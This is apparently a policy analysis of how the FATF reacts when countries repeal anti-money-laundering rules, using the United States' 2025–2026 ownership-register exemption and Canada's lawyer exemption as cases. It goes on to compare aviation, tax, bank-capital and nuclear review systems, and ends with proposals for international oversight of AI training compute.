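Even a good worldwide estimate would not justify the same rule everywhere. A rule could be worth $90 billion to the world because of what it stops in 30 financial centres, and still be a waste in a country with two small banks. De Koker suggests that when a small country's offshore sector is the real danger to others, the FATF should concentrate on that sector and leave less relevant weaknesses alone. A country like Nauru would then face pressure while it was licensing shell banks, and less once the banks had gone.

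## What happens when rules are relaxed

The critics' fifth premise is that the FATF will lower a country's rating if its government repeals a rule it thinks does more harm than good. In March 2025, the United States stopped requiring domestic companies to tell the Treasury who owns them. The FATF lowered the US rating on company ownership but did not put the country on the grey list. Canada has faced even milder consequences for keeping an exemption for lawyers. The FATF has also loosened some of its own rules, so it does not always push for more of them.

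### Reopening a rating between evaluations

The FATF can respond to a repeal before a country's next evaluation, under the "diminished compliance" section of its procedures. In the 2022 text, which the FATF has since amended, the process begins when a delegation or the secretariat learns that a country has significantly weakened its rules. If the plenary thinks the country has fallen to partially compliant or non-compliant on one of the six basic Recommendations, it may order a new review of that rating. For the other 34, it may ask the country to address the new gaps during ordinary follow-up. It may also ask for a report on any Immediate Outcome where results have become much worse.

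The FATF procedures give examples of changes that can lead to a review, including the repeal of an important law, a court ruling that makes part of the law unenforceable, and one that reduces investigators' powers. A government can therefore face a review because of a ruling it opposed in court. The secretariat asks the country for comments before the plenary decides, and the country can defend itself in writing or in person.

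Any delegation can also nominate a country for ICRG review if that country has "substantially backtracked" since its evaluation. If the plenary agrees, the country goes straight into active review, without the observation period that normally follows a bad evaluation. A country that repeals good laws could therefore reach the grey list sooner than one that never passed them.

The FATF's rules on follow-up and ICRG review have no comparable procedure for countries whose rules are too strict, such as one for raising a country's rating because it has dropped a law that cost too much or caught too few criminals. One stated aim of the process is to "encourage the implementation of higher standards".

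The ICRG can drop an item from a country's action plan when the country's risks change. A country can also ask for a better rating when the FATF has changed the standard, even if its own laws have not changed. If the FATF narrowed a Recommendation, a government that had never carried out the old version could get a better rating without changing anything. But that relief has to start with the FATF. A single country that finds a rule useless must persuade the other members to amend the standard, show that its own risk is low enough for an exemption where the standard allows one, or accept the lower rating.

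Countries can more safely drop rules that go beyond the FATF standard. A 2018 EU law required member states to open their registers of company owners to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the requirement as too great an intrusion on owners' privacy, and Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries closed their registers to the public. The FATF requires that the authorities can find out who owns a company, but only asks countries to consider public access, so the ruling did not by itself put any country's rating at risk. The fifth premise therefore applies mainly to rules that the standard requires. As the standard grows, it covers more of the rules a country might later want to drop.

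### The American ownership register

In most American states, people can set up a company without telling the state who will own it. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) described the American system as robust but found serious gaps in access to ownership information. It rated the country non-compliant on Recommendation 24, which covers company ownership, and gave it a low grade on Immediate Outcome 5, which covers whether criminals can hide behind companies and trusts in practice.

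The United States first dealt with the problem through the Treasury, which made banks identify the owners of their corporate customers. The FATF then raised the country's rating on customer checks from partially to largely compliant, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity. The requirement did little about companies that own a house or a yacht but have no American bank account.

Congress tried to fill the gap with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial intelligence unit. Reporting began on 1 January 2024, and by 26 March the FATF had raised the US rating on Recommendation 24 two steps, from non-compliant to largely compliant, according to FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024). Companies that already existed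 had until the end of the year to file, so the US got its new rating before most of them had to report. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen credited the upgrade to a decade of work, JD Supra reported.

In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all domestic companies from reporting their beneficial owners. The law firm Debevoise explains in *FinCEN Narrows Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting to Foreign Entities* (2025) that foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, but only their non-American owners. A foreign company owned entirely by Americans therefore doesn't have to name any owners. FinCEN expected that 0.6% of the companies originally covered would still have to report.

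The better rating still stood for about another 20 months, until the FATF published its new evaluation on 1 December 2026. Assessors were due in the country a year after the exemption, so the other members had little reason to reopen the rating early. A country that repealed a rule just after an evaluation might keep its rating even longer if nobody raised the matter.

### What the assessors objected to

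The assessors visited from 9 to 27 March 2026 and judged the United States by the rules in force at that time. They lowered its rating on Recommendation 24 to partially compliant. Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026), an opinion piece, quotes their reasons at length from the report. The assessors noted that the original rule would have covered 32 million companies, compared with an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year under the new one.

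That is about 0.04% of the original number, while FinCEN's 0.6% would be about 190,000 companies. The two figures may measure different things, since the assessors' estimate is for a single year. By either figure, more than 99% of the companies no longer had to report.

The assessors concluded that the United States "did not demonstrate" that the narrower rule "remains proportionate to the identified legal-person risks", meaning the risks from companies and similar entities. They also found no clear risk-based justification for letting foreign companies leave out their American owners. They did not treat the exemption as wrong in itself, so the country could in principle have kept its rating by showing that criminals seldom misuse American companies. That would have been very hard, because its own authorities have described many cases of such misuse.

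The assessors objected to the risk, while the government argued mostly about burdens. When FinCEN wrote the original rule in 2022, it estimated that compliance would cost businesses nearly $23 billion in the first year and less after that. Suppose the register would have prevented $2 billion of harm a year at a continuing cost of $5 billion. Dropping it would have been sensible, but the exemption could still have failed the assessors' test, because anonymous companies would have posed as much risk as before. If the register would have prevented $20 billion of harm, the exemption would have failed in the same way. Neither passage distinguishes between these cases, which is what the critics' account would predict.

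The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress and has no stake in the FATF's grades, found much the same weakness as the FATF. It reported in May 2026 that the Treasury had not determined how to address the gap that the exemption left (GAO, 2026).

The assessors asked for something slightly milder than a return to the old rule. They said the United States must give federal authorities timely access to accurate, current ownership information on domestic companies, but they did not insist on a federal register. The states could collect the information, for example, although the assessors found that state registries generally do not. They were blunter about American owners, asking the government to "remove the exemption".

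FinCEN instead issued a final rule on 11 August 2026 that made the exemptions permanent, and announced that it would delete the information it already held on Americans, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies* (2026). The rule also widened the exemptions a little, so that foreign companies no longer have to name Americans who helped them register.

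American officials had presumably read the criticism of the exemption in draft by August, given the FATF's usual timetable, but they went ahead anyway. FinCEN argued that privacy and information security justified deleting the data, and many commenters on its interim rule also wanted it deleted. FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies before the exemption. If it deletes them, a later government that wanted to satisfy the FATF would have to collect most of the information again.

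Despite these reversals, the country still has a better rating than before Congress passed the law. It went from non-compliant in 2016 to largely compliant in 2024 and partially compliant in 2026. Its grade on Immediate Outcome 5 was low in both evaluations. Part of the fall to partially compliant may reflect a harder test, because the FATF toughened Recommendation 24 in 2022 and the 2024 reviewers, who were finishing the previous round, probably applied the older text. But the reasons Pycraft quotes concern the exemptions, so the exemptions were probably the main cause.

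### Why the United States is not on the grey list

The United States received high or substantial grades on nine of the 11 Immediate Outcomes and was compliant or largely compliant with 30 Recommendations, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). It received low grades on the other two outcomes, ownership and the supervision of businesses outside finance. The supervision grade was low because lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies still have no comprehensive duties.

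The FATF refers a country to the ICRG, the first step towards the grey list, if it meets any one of four tests.

| Test for referral to the ICRG | Threshold | United States, 2026 | Canada, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| The same ratings among the six basic Recommendations | 3 | Probably below 3 | 0 |
| Outcomes graded low or moderate, at least two of them low | 9 | 2, both low | 5, none low |
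| Outcomes graded low | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The United States is far from three of these thresholds. It would need five more weak ratings to meet the first, seven more weak outcomes to meet the third and four more outcomes rated low to meet the fourth.

The second test requires weak ratings on three of the six basic Recommendations, and the totals alone do not show whether the country meets it. In March 2024 it had a weak rating on only one of the six, the one on reporting suspicious transactions. Of its ten weak ratings in 2026, two are for the ownership of companies and trusts, and three more are probably for the duties and supervision of the professions it leaves out. To meet the test, three of the remaining five or so would have to be among the basic six. That is possible but unlikely, because the assessors praised the country's supervision of banks.

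The published rules were therefore almost certainly enough to keep the United States off the grey list, without favours from other members. They also put it in enhanced follow-up, because a low rating on a single outcome is enough for that. In about October 2029, experts from other governments will judge whether the United States has carried out its Key Recommended Actions. That will be after the next presidential election, so a different administration may have to account for the exemption.

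### Whether powerful states are spared

Before the US evaluation report came out, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* raised the question of whether the country would ever be grey-listed. Many smaller countries have wondered the same thing, since no G7 member has ever been on the grey list. It is reasonable to be suspicious of a body in which G7 governments have so much influence.

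FATF membership does not protect a country from grey-listing. South Africa was a member when the FATF listed it, as were Türkiye in 2021 and Iceland, a rich NATO country, in 2019. The assessors also reported American weaknesses openly, giving the United States a grade of "low", the worst available.

The United States has a good case that its system deserves better treatment than its ownership rules alone would suggest. ABC Color reports that between 2021 and 2025 the country convicted 6,441 people of money laundering, recovered more than $18 billion in criminal assets and returned about $5 billion to victims. TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion in penalties after failing to report suspicious activity promptly in a case that involved more than $400 million. A country without a useful ownership register can still be risky for launderers if its police and prosecutors are good. These totals don't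 measure how much laundering the authorities missed, but they show that the high grades had some basis.

The charge is more convincing when it is about who wrote the thresholds. Members rejected a rule that would have referred any country with even one low grade, which would have included the United States in both 2016 and 2026. The members who voted all knew roughly how they would do under the thresholds.

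Every low grade also counts equally toward the referral thresholds. Suppose 1,000 foreign criminals hide money behind American companies and ten behind the companies of a small island. A low grade on ownership adds one to each country's total. The island may also have weak courts and few trained investigators, and so get enough other low grades to be referred, while the United States is not. This way of counting makes more sense for finding countries whose whole system is failing than for protecting other countries from the largest dangers. The ICRG does consider size when it decides which referred countries to put first, but by then the United States is no longer under consideration.

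Nominations are more open to political influence. In 2025, a delegation could have argued that exempting more than 99% of companies was serious backtracking, but there is no public sign that any did. Even then, changing the country's status would have required consensus in the plenary, which one close ally could have blocked.

Listing would probably also hurt the United States less than it hurts most countries. A bank in London can close the account of a small bank in Laos without much loss, but no London bank can easily do without dollars. The Treasury did not seem very worried. Pycraft notes that in November 2026 it announced the result under a headline saying the FATF had recognized how effective the American system was.

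The assessors marked the United States down, and the FATF applied its rules as written. Powerful states are spared mainly because they helped design those rules and have less to fear from a bad grade. The US case also limits the critics' argument. Their second premise, that low grades bring penalties larger than the cost of complying, seems not to have held for the United States, although their fifth did.

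### Canada's lawyers

Parliament brought lawyers under Canada's anti-money-laundering law in the early 2000s, and the profession challenged this in court. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the rules were unconstitutional as they applied to lawyers, because they let officials search law offices without enough protection for confidential papers and required lawyers to collect information on their clients that the state could then use. The provincial law societies, which regulate the profession, have their own rules on checking clients' identities and refusing large amounts of cash.

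The judges considered whether fighting money laundering justified the harm to clients and lawyers, and whether a less intrusive law would have worked. The FATF's assessors do not ask this, and the FATF still counts the exemption as a gap. McCarthy Tétrault lists it among the areas where Canada received weaker grades in 2026, and thinks it may be among the harder ones to reform.

Yet the 2026 evaluation placed Canada in regular follow-up, whereas the 2016 one had led to enhanced follow-up. Canada had four partially compliant ratings and five moderate outcomes in 2026, and one more of either would have put it in enhanced follow-up again.

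According to Legal 500, Canada's four partially compliant ratings cover confiscation, company ownership, the supervision of banks and the supervision of other businesses. None is for Recommendation 22 or 23, which set out what lawyers, estate agents and similar professions must do, so the assessors must have considered Canada's gaps on those two Recommendations minor at most, even though the federal law does not cover lawyers. Perhaps they gave weight to the law societies' own rules, or to Canada's coverage of other important professions, including accountants and estate agents. The United States covers none of these professions and received a low grade for supervising them.

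A country can evidently keep an exemption it cares about if the rest of its system is good enough to make up for the lost marks. Canada could do this more easily than a poor country, which may already be at a threshold where it can't lose a single mark. Assessors compare a country's laws with the standard, not with its laws ten years earlier, so whether it repealed a rule or never had it matters little at an evaluation. Backtracking counts separately only between evaluations, when another member can complain about it.

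### When the FATF loosens its own rules

Relaxing a rule is safest for a country when the FATF has relaxed it first. The FATF has relaxed Recommendation 8, on charities, more than any other recommendation. The original version, from October 2001, described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. By 2012 the FATF also expected countries to make many of them register, publish annual accounts and keep detailed records.

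In June 2016 the FATF dropped the claim that charities were particularly vulnerable. It asked countries to identify the organisations at risk and concentrate on them. Registration and annual accounts became examples of measures a country might use if the risk justified them. A government that had imposed all of these measures on every non-profit, including village football clubs, could now stop without losing its rating. The FATF kept the Recommendation but narrowed it by removing duties that had applied to many harmless organisations.

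The 2023 revision did less to change what countries must do to charities than to make excessive measures easier to criticise. Measures must now be focused and proportionate, and must not unduly disrupt legitimate work. This gives assessors a basis for marking down a government that treats every charity as suspect, and is the clearest case in the standard of pressure on governments to restrict less. Governments must also assess the risks to charities and review their measures, so officials may have more work even though most charities should have less.

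The narrower rule does not force a government to repeal an old law, and a government that uses terrorism rules against its critics can tolerate a poor rating on one Recommendation. Its neighbours have little reason to complain, because its strict control of its own charities does them no obvious harm.

### What "proportionate" means

The changes of 2025 are harder to classify. In October 2024 the FATF asked for comments on replacing "commensurate" with "proportionate" in Recommendation 1, which sets out the risk-based approach. The FATF's *Public Consultation Document for R1 INR1 INR10 INR15* (2024) defined a "proportionate or commensurate" measure as one that "appropriately corresponds to the level of identified risk and effectively mitigates the risks". The compliance-software firm Avallone reports in *FATF Strengthens Risk-Based Approach in Latest Recommendations* that the FATF adopted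 the change.

The replacement by itself removed no requirements, because the proposed definition gives both words the same meaning. The FATF hoped the new wording would set clearer expectations and be closer to the language used by people who work on access to banking.

The definition also leaves out much of what lawyers usually mean by proportionality. When the European and Canadian judges struck down the rules on registers and lawyers, they asked whether the harm to the people affected was justified. Under the FATF's definition, a measure that matches the risk and reduces it can be proportionate even if it costs ten times what it saves. A court might call such a measure disproportionate, but an assessor applying the FATF's wording would have no clear reason to.

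The other change of 2025 was substantive. It requires governments to allow and encourage simplified checks where risks are lower, which narrows a duty on banks and creates a new one for governments. The benefit still depends on whether cautious banks use simplified checks.

The FATF promoted proportionality as relief for low-risk customers, but its assessors also applied it against the American exemption. The United States had to show that a narrower rule was proportionate to its risks, though nobody had asked it to show this for the wider rule when the FATF raised its grade in 2024. If assessors required a justification for both, the principle would apply equally to rules that are too broad and rules that are too narrow.

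### Poorer countries and the Dallas forum

In October 2026 the FATF agreed to tailor its assessments of low-capacity countries, but it removed no duties from the standard. A tailored assessment might spare a small finance ministry from collecting statistics on a tiny securities market, and let the assessors spend their time on cash smuggling instead. That would be useful, but the country would still have to pass the same laws to receive the same legal ratings. The change would reduce the pressure to adopt unsuitable rules only if assessors also gave those rules less weight in the ratings.

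As of the October plenary, the FATF was also still planning a policy statement on how countries should interpret the risk-based approach, and had scheduled a forum in Dallas for 1–2 December 2026. The statement could matter more than a policy statement normally would, because the plenary's interpretations bind assessors at once. But if it only urged banks to be sensible, it would repeat what the FATF has been telling them for years.

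The FATF lets governments drop a measure only on evidence that the risk is low. If it also accepted evidence that the measure had failed, a country in the position of the United States could defend an exemption with figures on what the register had cost and how many cases it had helped solve. Assessors could still reject the figures, but they would have to consider them.

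## Other international review systems compared

The FATF has governments review one another, its bad grades can bring outside penalties, and nobody can measure well whether its rules reduce crime. Because the FATF combines all three features, its record alone can't show which of them pushes states towards broader rules. Four other international systems combine them differently. Aviation safety audits and tax-transparency reviews carry outside penalties, while nuclear inspections and reviews of bank-capital rules carry no automatic ones.

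### Aviation safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards for civil aviation and audits how well governments supervise their airlines, airports and air traffic control. At its 1992 Assembly, members worried that some states seemed unable to provide this supervision, according to the SKYbrary article *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*. ICAO began mandatory audits in 1999. The auditors are ICAO staff and specialists on loan from national authorities.

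They work through a fixed list of questions. The country's score, as ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains, is

*score (%) = 100 × satisfactory answers / applicable questions*

A country that satisfies 490 of 700 applicable ICAO questions scores 70%. If ICAO adds 50 questions and the country fails them all, its score drops to 65%, even though its own practices are the same. The FATF's crypto rules lowered ratings for Recommendation 15 in the same way.

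ICAO publishes each state's score, along with a "significant safety concern", or red flag, for governments whose supervision is too weak. ICAO's *USOAP Results* notes that the flag does not necessarily mean a particular airline or aircraft is unsafe.

Other governments impose the penalty for failing to meet ICAO standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) itself checks whether foreign regulators meet those standards when their airlines fly to the United States or share flight codes with American carriers, according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. It puts regulators that fail in Category 2.

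ICAO red-flagged Thailand in June 2015. The National's *Thai airlines to boost flights after removal of safety concerns* reported that Thai airlines could keep their existing routes but could not add international ones. The FAA then put Thailand in Category 2, which barred its airlines from starting or expanding services to the United States. Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) gives a shortage of technical officers as one reason for the Category 2 rating.

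Thailand set up a new aviation authority within four months, according to Airwise's *ICAO Removes Thailand’s Aviation Safety Red Flag* (2017). ICAO inspected it in September 2017 and lifted the red flag in October. The FAA restored Thailand's top rating only in April 2025, after a reassessment that found 36 more failings, according to the Thai regulator CAAT's own account, *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade*. American restrictions outlasted ICAO's flag by seven and a half years, much as the EU's listing of the United Arab Emirates outlasted the FATF's.

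ICAO's audits have grown too. They first covered crew licensing, flight operations and aircraft airworthiness, and in 2005 ICAO added accident investigation, air navigation and airports. The list of audit questions eventually reached about 1,000. An expert group then warned of an "ever-increasing demand and burden" on states and ICAO, according to ICAO's *USOAP CMA Protocol Questions* (2024). It advised ICAO to cut the list by 10–20%, remove questions that went beyond binding standards, and never let the total rise again. ICAO deleted 178 questions but kept the safety standards behind them in force, and the 2020 edition had 790 questions.

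The ceiling on the number of questions lasted for one edition. ICAO's *USOAP Update* (2025) gives the 2024 total as 851. The added questions are mainly about safety management, which means looking for hazards before they cause an accident. ICAO had previously assessed states' safety programmes in a separate, voluntary and confidential exercise. It reported that only six countries had gone through this by January 2025. According to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), auditors were due to start using the new safety-management questions in ordinary, compulsory audits from August 2026.

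ICAO does more than the FATF to consider the burden its rules impose. Experts who propose a new standard fill in ICAO's *Impact Assessment* form, which covers how long states and industry would need to carry it out, and ICAO adds whether auditors would need new questions. A similar ICAO template, for rules on airport border formalities, has spaces for the cost to states and industry. A working paper for ICAO's 2022 Assembly suggested that inaccurate estimates were one reason states had trouble meeting deadlines. ICAO's founding treaty also lets a state depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO of the difference.

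Aviation safety is also easier to measure than money laundering, because investigators can count crashes. Fatal accidents have fallen since the 1970s, and ICAO partly credits its audits, along with better technology and other measures. ICAO estimates how many accidents would otherwise have happened by applying the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 to later traffic. This assumes flying would have become no safer after 1999 without these efforts, so the estimate can't show how much the audits contributed.

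### Tax-transparency reviews

The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which the OECD hosts, reviews whether its more than 170 members help one another find money that taxpayers hide abroad. Officials from other members assess each country with the secretariat's help, and the forum publishes the report with a rating on a four-step scale like the FATF's. The forum rated the United States "largely compliant" in 2018, according to a report on the country that it adopted in June 2026 (OECD 2026).

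The forum imposes no sanctions, but the European Union uses the forum's ratings to decide which countries to put on its tax blacklist. In February 2020 the EU blacklisted Panama because its rating was below "largely compliant". A month later Panama passed a law creating a register of company owners. The FATF had grey-listed Panama in 2019 and was demanding similar reforms, so it is impossible to say how much the tax listing contributed to the law.

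The tax standard has grown as quickly as the FATF's. In 2009 it required tax offices to answer other countries' questions about particular taxpayers. The forum's second round of reviews, from 2016, added information about beneficial owners, using the FATF's definition. A separate 2014 standard required governments to send each other details of foreigners' bank accounts every year without being asked. The OECD has since extended automatic reporting to crypto.

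There is some evidence that automatic exchange works. The economists Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage estimated in 2020 that it reduced foreigners' deposits in offshore centres by 11.5%. They also found signs that money had moved to the United States, which never joined. The EU has blacklisted the American territories of Guam and American Samoa, but not the United States itself.

### Bank-capital reviews

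The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors from the main financial centres. It sets standards for capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. Since 2012, teams from member authorities have checked members' rules against Basel III, the latest version of the standards. They publish full reports and grade the rules as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

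By late 2014 the Basel Committee had found Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada compliant, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014). In December it graded the European Union "materially non-compliant" overall. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* noted that no other jurisdiction had been graded that low. The law firm A&O Shearman listed the EU's 14 component grades as eight compliant, four largely compliant, one materially non-compliant and one non-compliant.

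The worst grade was for an exemption on derivatives. An airline might, for example, agree with a bank on a fixed price for next year's fuel. If the airline's finances then weaken, the contract is worth less to the bank because the airline may not pay. Basel III requires capital against such losses. The EU exempted trades with most non-financial companies, pension funds and governments, partly because banks would have passed the cost on to customers who were only trying to reduce their risks.

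The rating agency Fitch said that fixing the main faults would require changes to EU law, according to The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014). Open Risk Manual's *BCBS D300* records that the committee welcomed the Europeans' commitment to converge on its standards. The EU rewrote its capital law in 2019 and 2024 and adopted more of the Basel standard each time, including a limit on how far banks can use their own models to reduce their capital. But it kept the derivatives exemption both times, and ten years after the bad grade it had faced no penalty.

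Other countries would have found it hard to restrict European banks, because doing so would have disrupted everyone's markets. According to the World Economic Forum article, 14 of the world's 30 most important banks were headquartered in the EU.

The Basel standard nevertheless grew from 30 pages in its first version of 1988 to 347 in the second and 616 in the third, by the count of Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England. The committee wrote nearly all of this before the peer reviews began. It has also loosened its requirements at times. In January 2013 it let banks count more kinds of asset towards their emergency cash reserves and gave them until 2019 to meet the full requirement. A 2010 committee study compared the economic growth lost to higher capital with the expected savings from fewer banking crises, a kind of calculation that FATF evaluations lack.

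### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employs its own inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Some proposals for controlling AI hardware, including *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), use the agency as a model. The IAEA publishes its conclusions every year but keeps most details about each country confidential.

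Under the ordinary agreements from the 1970s, IAEA inspectors mainly checked material that the state had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, which had such an agreement, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which a state must report more of its nuclear activities, from uranium mining to the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice.

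Unlike a revised FATF Recommendation, the Additional Protocol binds only states that accept it. At the end of 2024, 137 states without nuclear weapons had both an ordinary safeguards agreement and the Protocol in force, and another 47 had only the ordinary agreement, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Brazil and Argentina have not signed the Protocol. Brazil, which enriches uranium with centrifuges of its own design, has said it will accept no new obligations while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. Egypt also refuses the Protocol, citing Israel's absence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

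A state that stays out of the Additional Protocol gets a weaker endorsement. The IAEA concluded for 2024 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with the Protocol. It does not draw that conclusion about states without the Protocol, because its inspectors have too little access to rule out secret activities. Refusing the Protocol can also make it harder to buy enrichment technology, though the main exporting countries wrote their rules so that Brazil and Argentina could still qualify through their own joint inspection agency.

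States face political pressure to sign. In 2026 the EU called on all remaining states to bring the Protocol into force "without further delay", in a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Guinea and Somalia brought it into force that year, nearly three decades after the IAEA adopted it, and had faced no obvious consequences for waiting.

The IAEA also reduces its demands in some cases. States with very little nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most ordinary inspections, although the agency tightened the protocol's terms in 2005. The agency can also cut back routine inspections of a country's declared material when it is satisfied that the country has no undeclared material, so a country can gain some relief by accepting the broader rules.

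Severe penalties are possible, but they depend on political decisions, and they did not make Iran accept broader inspections for long. The IAEA's board of 35 governments can report a state to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto sanctions. After the board reported Iran in 2006, Iran stopped applying the Protocol, which it had been following voluntarily. In 2015 the Security Council agreed to end seven earlier resolutions on Iran once it received a specified IAEA report, according to the text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Iran resumed the Protocol in 2016, stopped again in 2021 after the United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal, and came back under UN sanctions in September 2025.

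### The five systems side by side

| | FATF | Aviation | Tax transparency | Bank capital | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grades | Officials from other governments | ICAO staff and experts on loan from states | Officials from other governments, with the secretariat | Officials from other members | IAEA inspectors |
| What the public sees | Full reports, grades, lists | Scores and red flags | Full reports and ratings | Full reports and grades | Yearly conclusions, few details |
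| After a bad result | Follow-up, possible listing, reactions of banks and investors | Plan to correct faults, possible flight restrictions | Follow-up, possible EU listing | Publicity | Possible referral to the Security Council |
| How the standard changed | From drug money to terrorism, weapons and crypto | More areas audited; questions cut, then increased | From answering requests to automatic exchange | From 30 pages to 616, with some loosening | Optional Protocol added in 1997 |
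| Can a state refuse a change? | Only by accepting a lower grade or proving low risk | It can notify a difference | Only by risking a lower rating or listing | Yes, at the price of a bad grade | Yes, by not signing |
| Example | South Africa passed laws before its listing | Thailand replaced its regulator | Panama created an ownership register | The EU kept its exemption | Brazil has not signed |
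| Is success measurable? | Hardly | Largely, through accidents | Partly, through offshore deposits | Partly, but crises are rare | Partly, but secret programmes are hard to rule out |

### What goes with escalation

Peer review is not necessary for a standard to grow. All five standards grew, but the IAEA extended its inspections without any peer review, and the Basel Committee wrote its longest standard before its members began grading one another. The common factor seems to be an embarrassing failure, such as Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the 2008 banking crisis or the attacks of September 2001.

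The systems differ more in what happens to a state that declines to follow a new rule. Thailand replaced its regulator when its airlines could not expand, while the EU kept its derivatives exemption and Brazil stayed out of the Additional Protocol. This suggests that states follow a growing standard because of outside penalties.

But Thailand is also much less powerful than the EU. The United States dropped its ownership register despite the FATF's penalties, so perhaps powerful states resist under any system. The nuclear case helps to separate the effect of power from the effect of penalties. Guinea and Somalia are neither rich nor powerful, yet they could leave the Protocol aside for decades. They have hardly any nuclear industry, so they may have had more urgent things to do. Still, the FATF does not give that choice even to a country with hardly any banks, such as Nauru after 2005.

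Countries also follow rules that suit them when there is no penalty for breaking them. Brazil was found compliant with Basel III in 2013, although the Basel Committee could have done little about a bad grade. Brazil accepted bank rules that it presumably found useful and refused inspections that it thought would expose its technology. Without a strong penalty, it decided according to its own view of the benefits and drawbacks, which critics say the FATF prevents countries from doing.

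There is less evidence that the growth of rules depends on whether anyone can measure success. ICAO has the most measurable aim, and it cut its list of questions, but its experts were mainly worried about paperwork and never claimed that accident figures showed the deleted questions were useless. The list then grew again. The tax standard also kept expanding, even though economists could measure some of its effects. Measurement may help a body choose better rules without leading it to adopt fewer.

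Five systems are too few to settle the question, and differences in what they review complicate the comparison. Thai citizens fly on Thai airlines, so Thailand's government had an incentive to improve safety even without restrictions on flights. Governments have less incentive to adopt anti-money-laundering rules, so the aviation case may make penalties look more effective than they would be without that incentive.

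## Proposals for international compute oversight modelled on the FATF

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international bodies to oversee the computing power behind advanced AI, some modelled on the FATF. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan. Its proposed body would certify governments that regulate AI to a common standard, and member countries would restrict trade with uncertified ones.

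### Why compute is the point of control

Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on thousands of specialised chips that work together in a data centre. Researchers call these chips, and the time spent running them, "compute".

Ansari gives three reasons why governments can control compute more easily than the data and algorithms that also go into a model. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need a lot of equipment and electricity. Governments can deny people advanced chips through export controls and licences. And regulators can measure compute, so they can set an exact amount in a rule.

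The supply chain would also make compute easier to oversee. The United States and its allies control the manufacture of the most advanced chips, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies, and only a few of those companies have enough to train the largest models. Cloud companies charge by the hour, so they already record how many hours each customer uses. To find out who was training a large model, a government could start with the billing records of a few companies. Money-laundering investigators, by contrast, have to deal with thousands of banks, where a criminal's deposit looks much like anyone else's.

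This control is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, since the company would be reporting on itself. Compute is also only a rough guide to danger. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that some specialised models raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons even though they need little compute. Egan and Heim would leave such models to other safeguards.

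### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. As *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains, the threshold can be either a total number of operations (FLOP) or the speed at which chips perform them (FLOP/s). A total suits rules about models, while a speed suits rules about data centres, which can run many models over the years.

The total for a training run is

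*C = n · s · t*

where *n* is the number of chips, *s* is the number of operations each chip actually performs per second, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 1,000 chips running for 29 days perform about 10²⁴ operations.

Governments and researchers have chosen compute thresholds that differ by up to a factor of 100. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but another order revoked it in January 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

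| Training compute (FLOP) | Chips needed for a 29-day run | Use of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | Licensing example in Trager and colleagues; ban in the 2025 draft agreement |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | Reporting under the revoked US order |

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, although *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the existing thresholds as all close to 10²⁶, which would make them easy to harmonise. An international body's choice between the two figures would matter a great deal to a company whose model falls between them.

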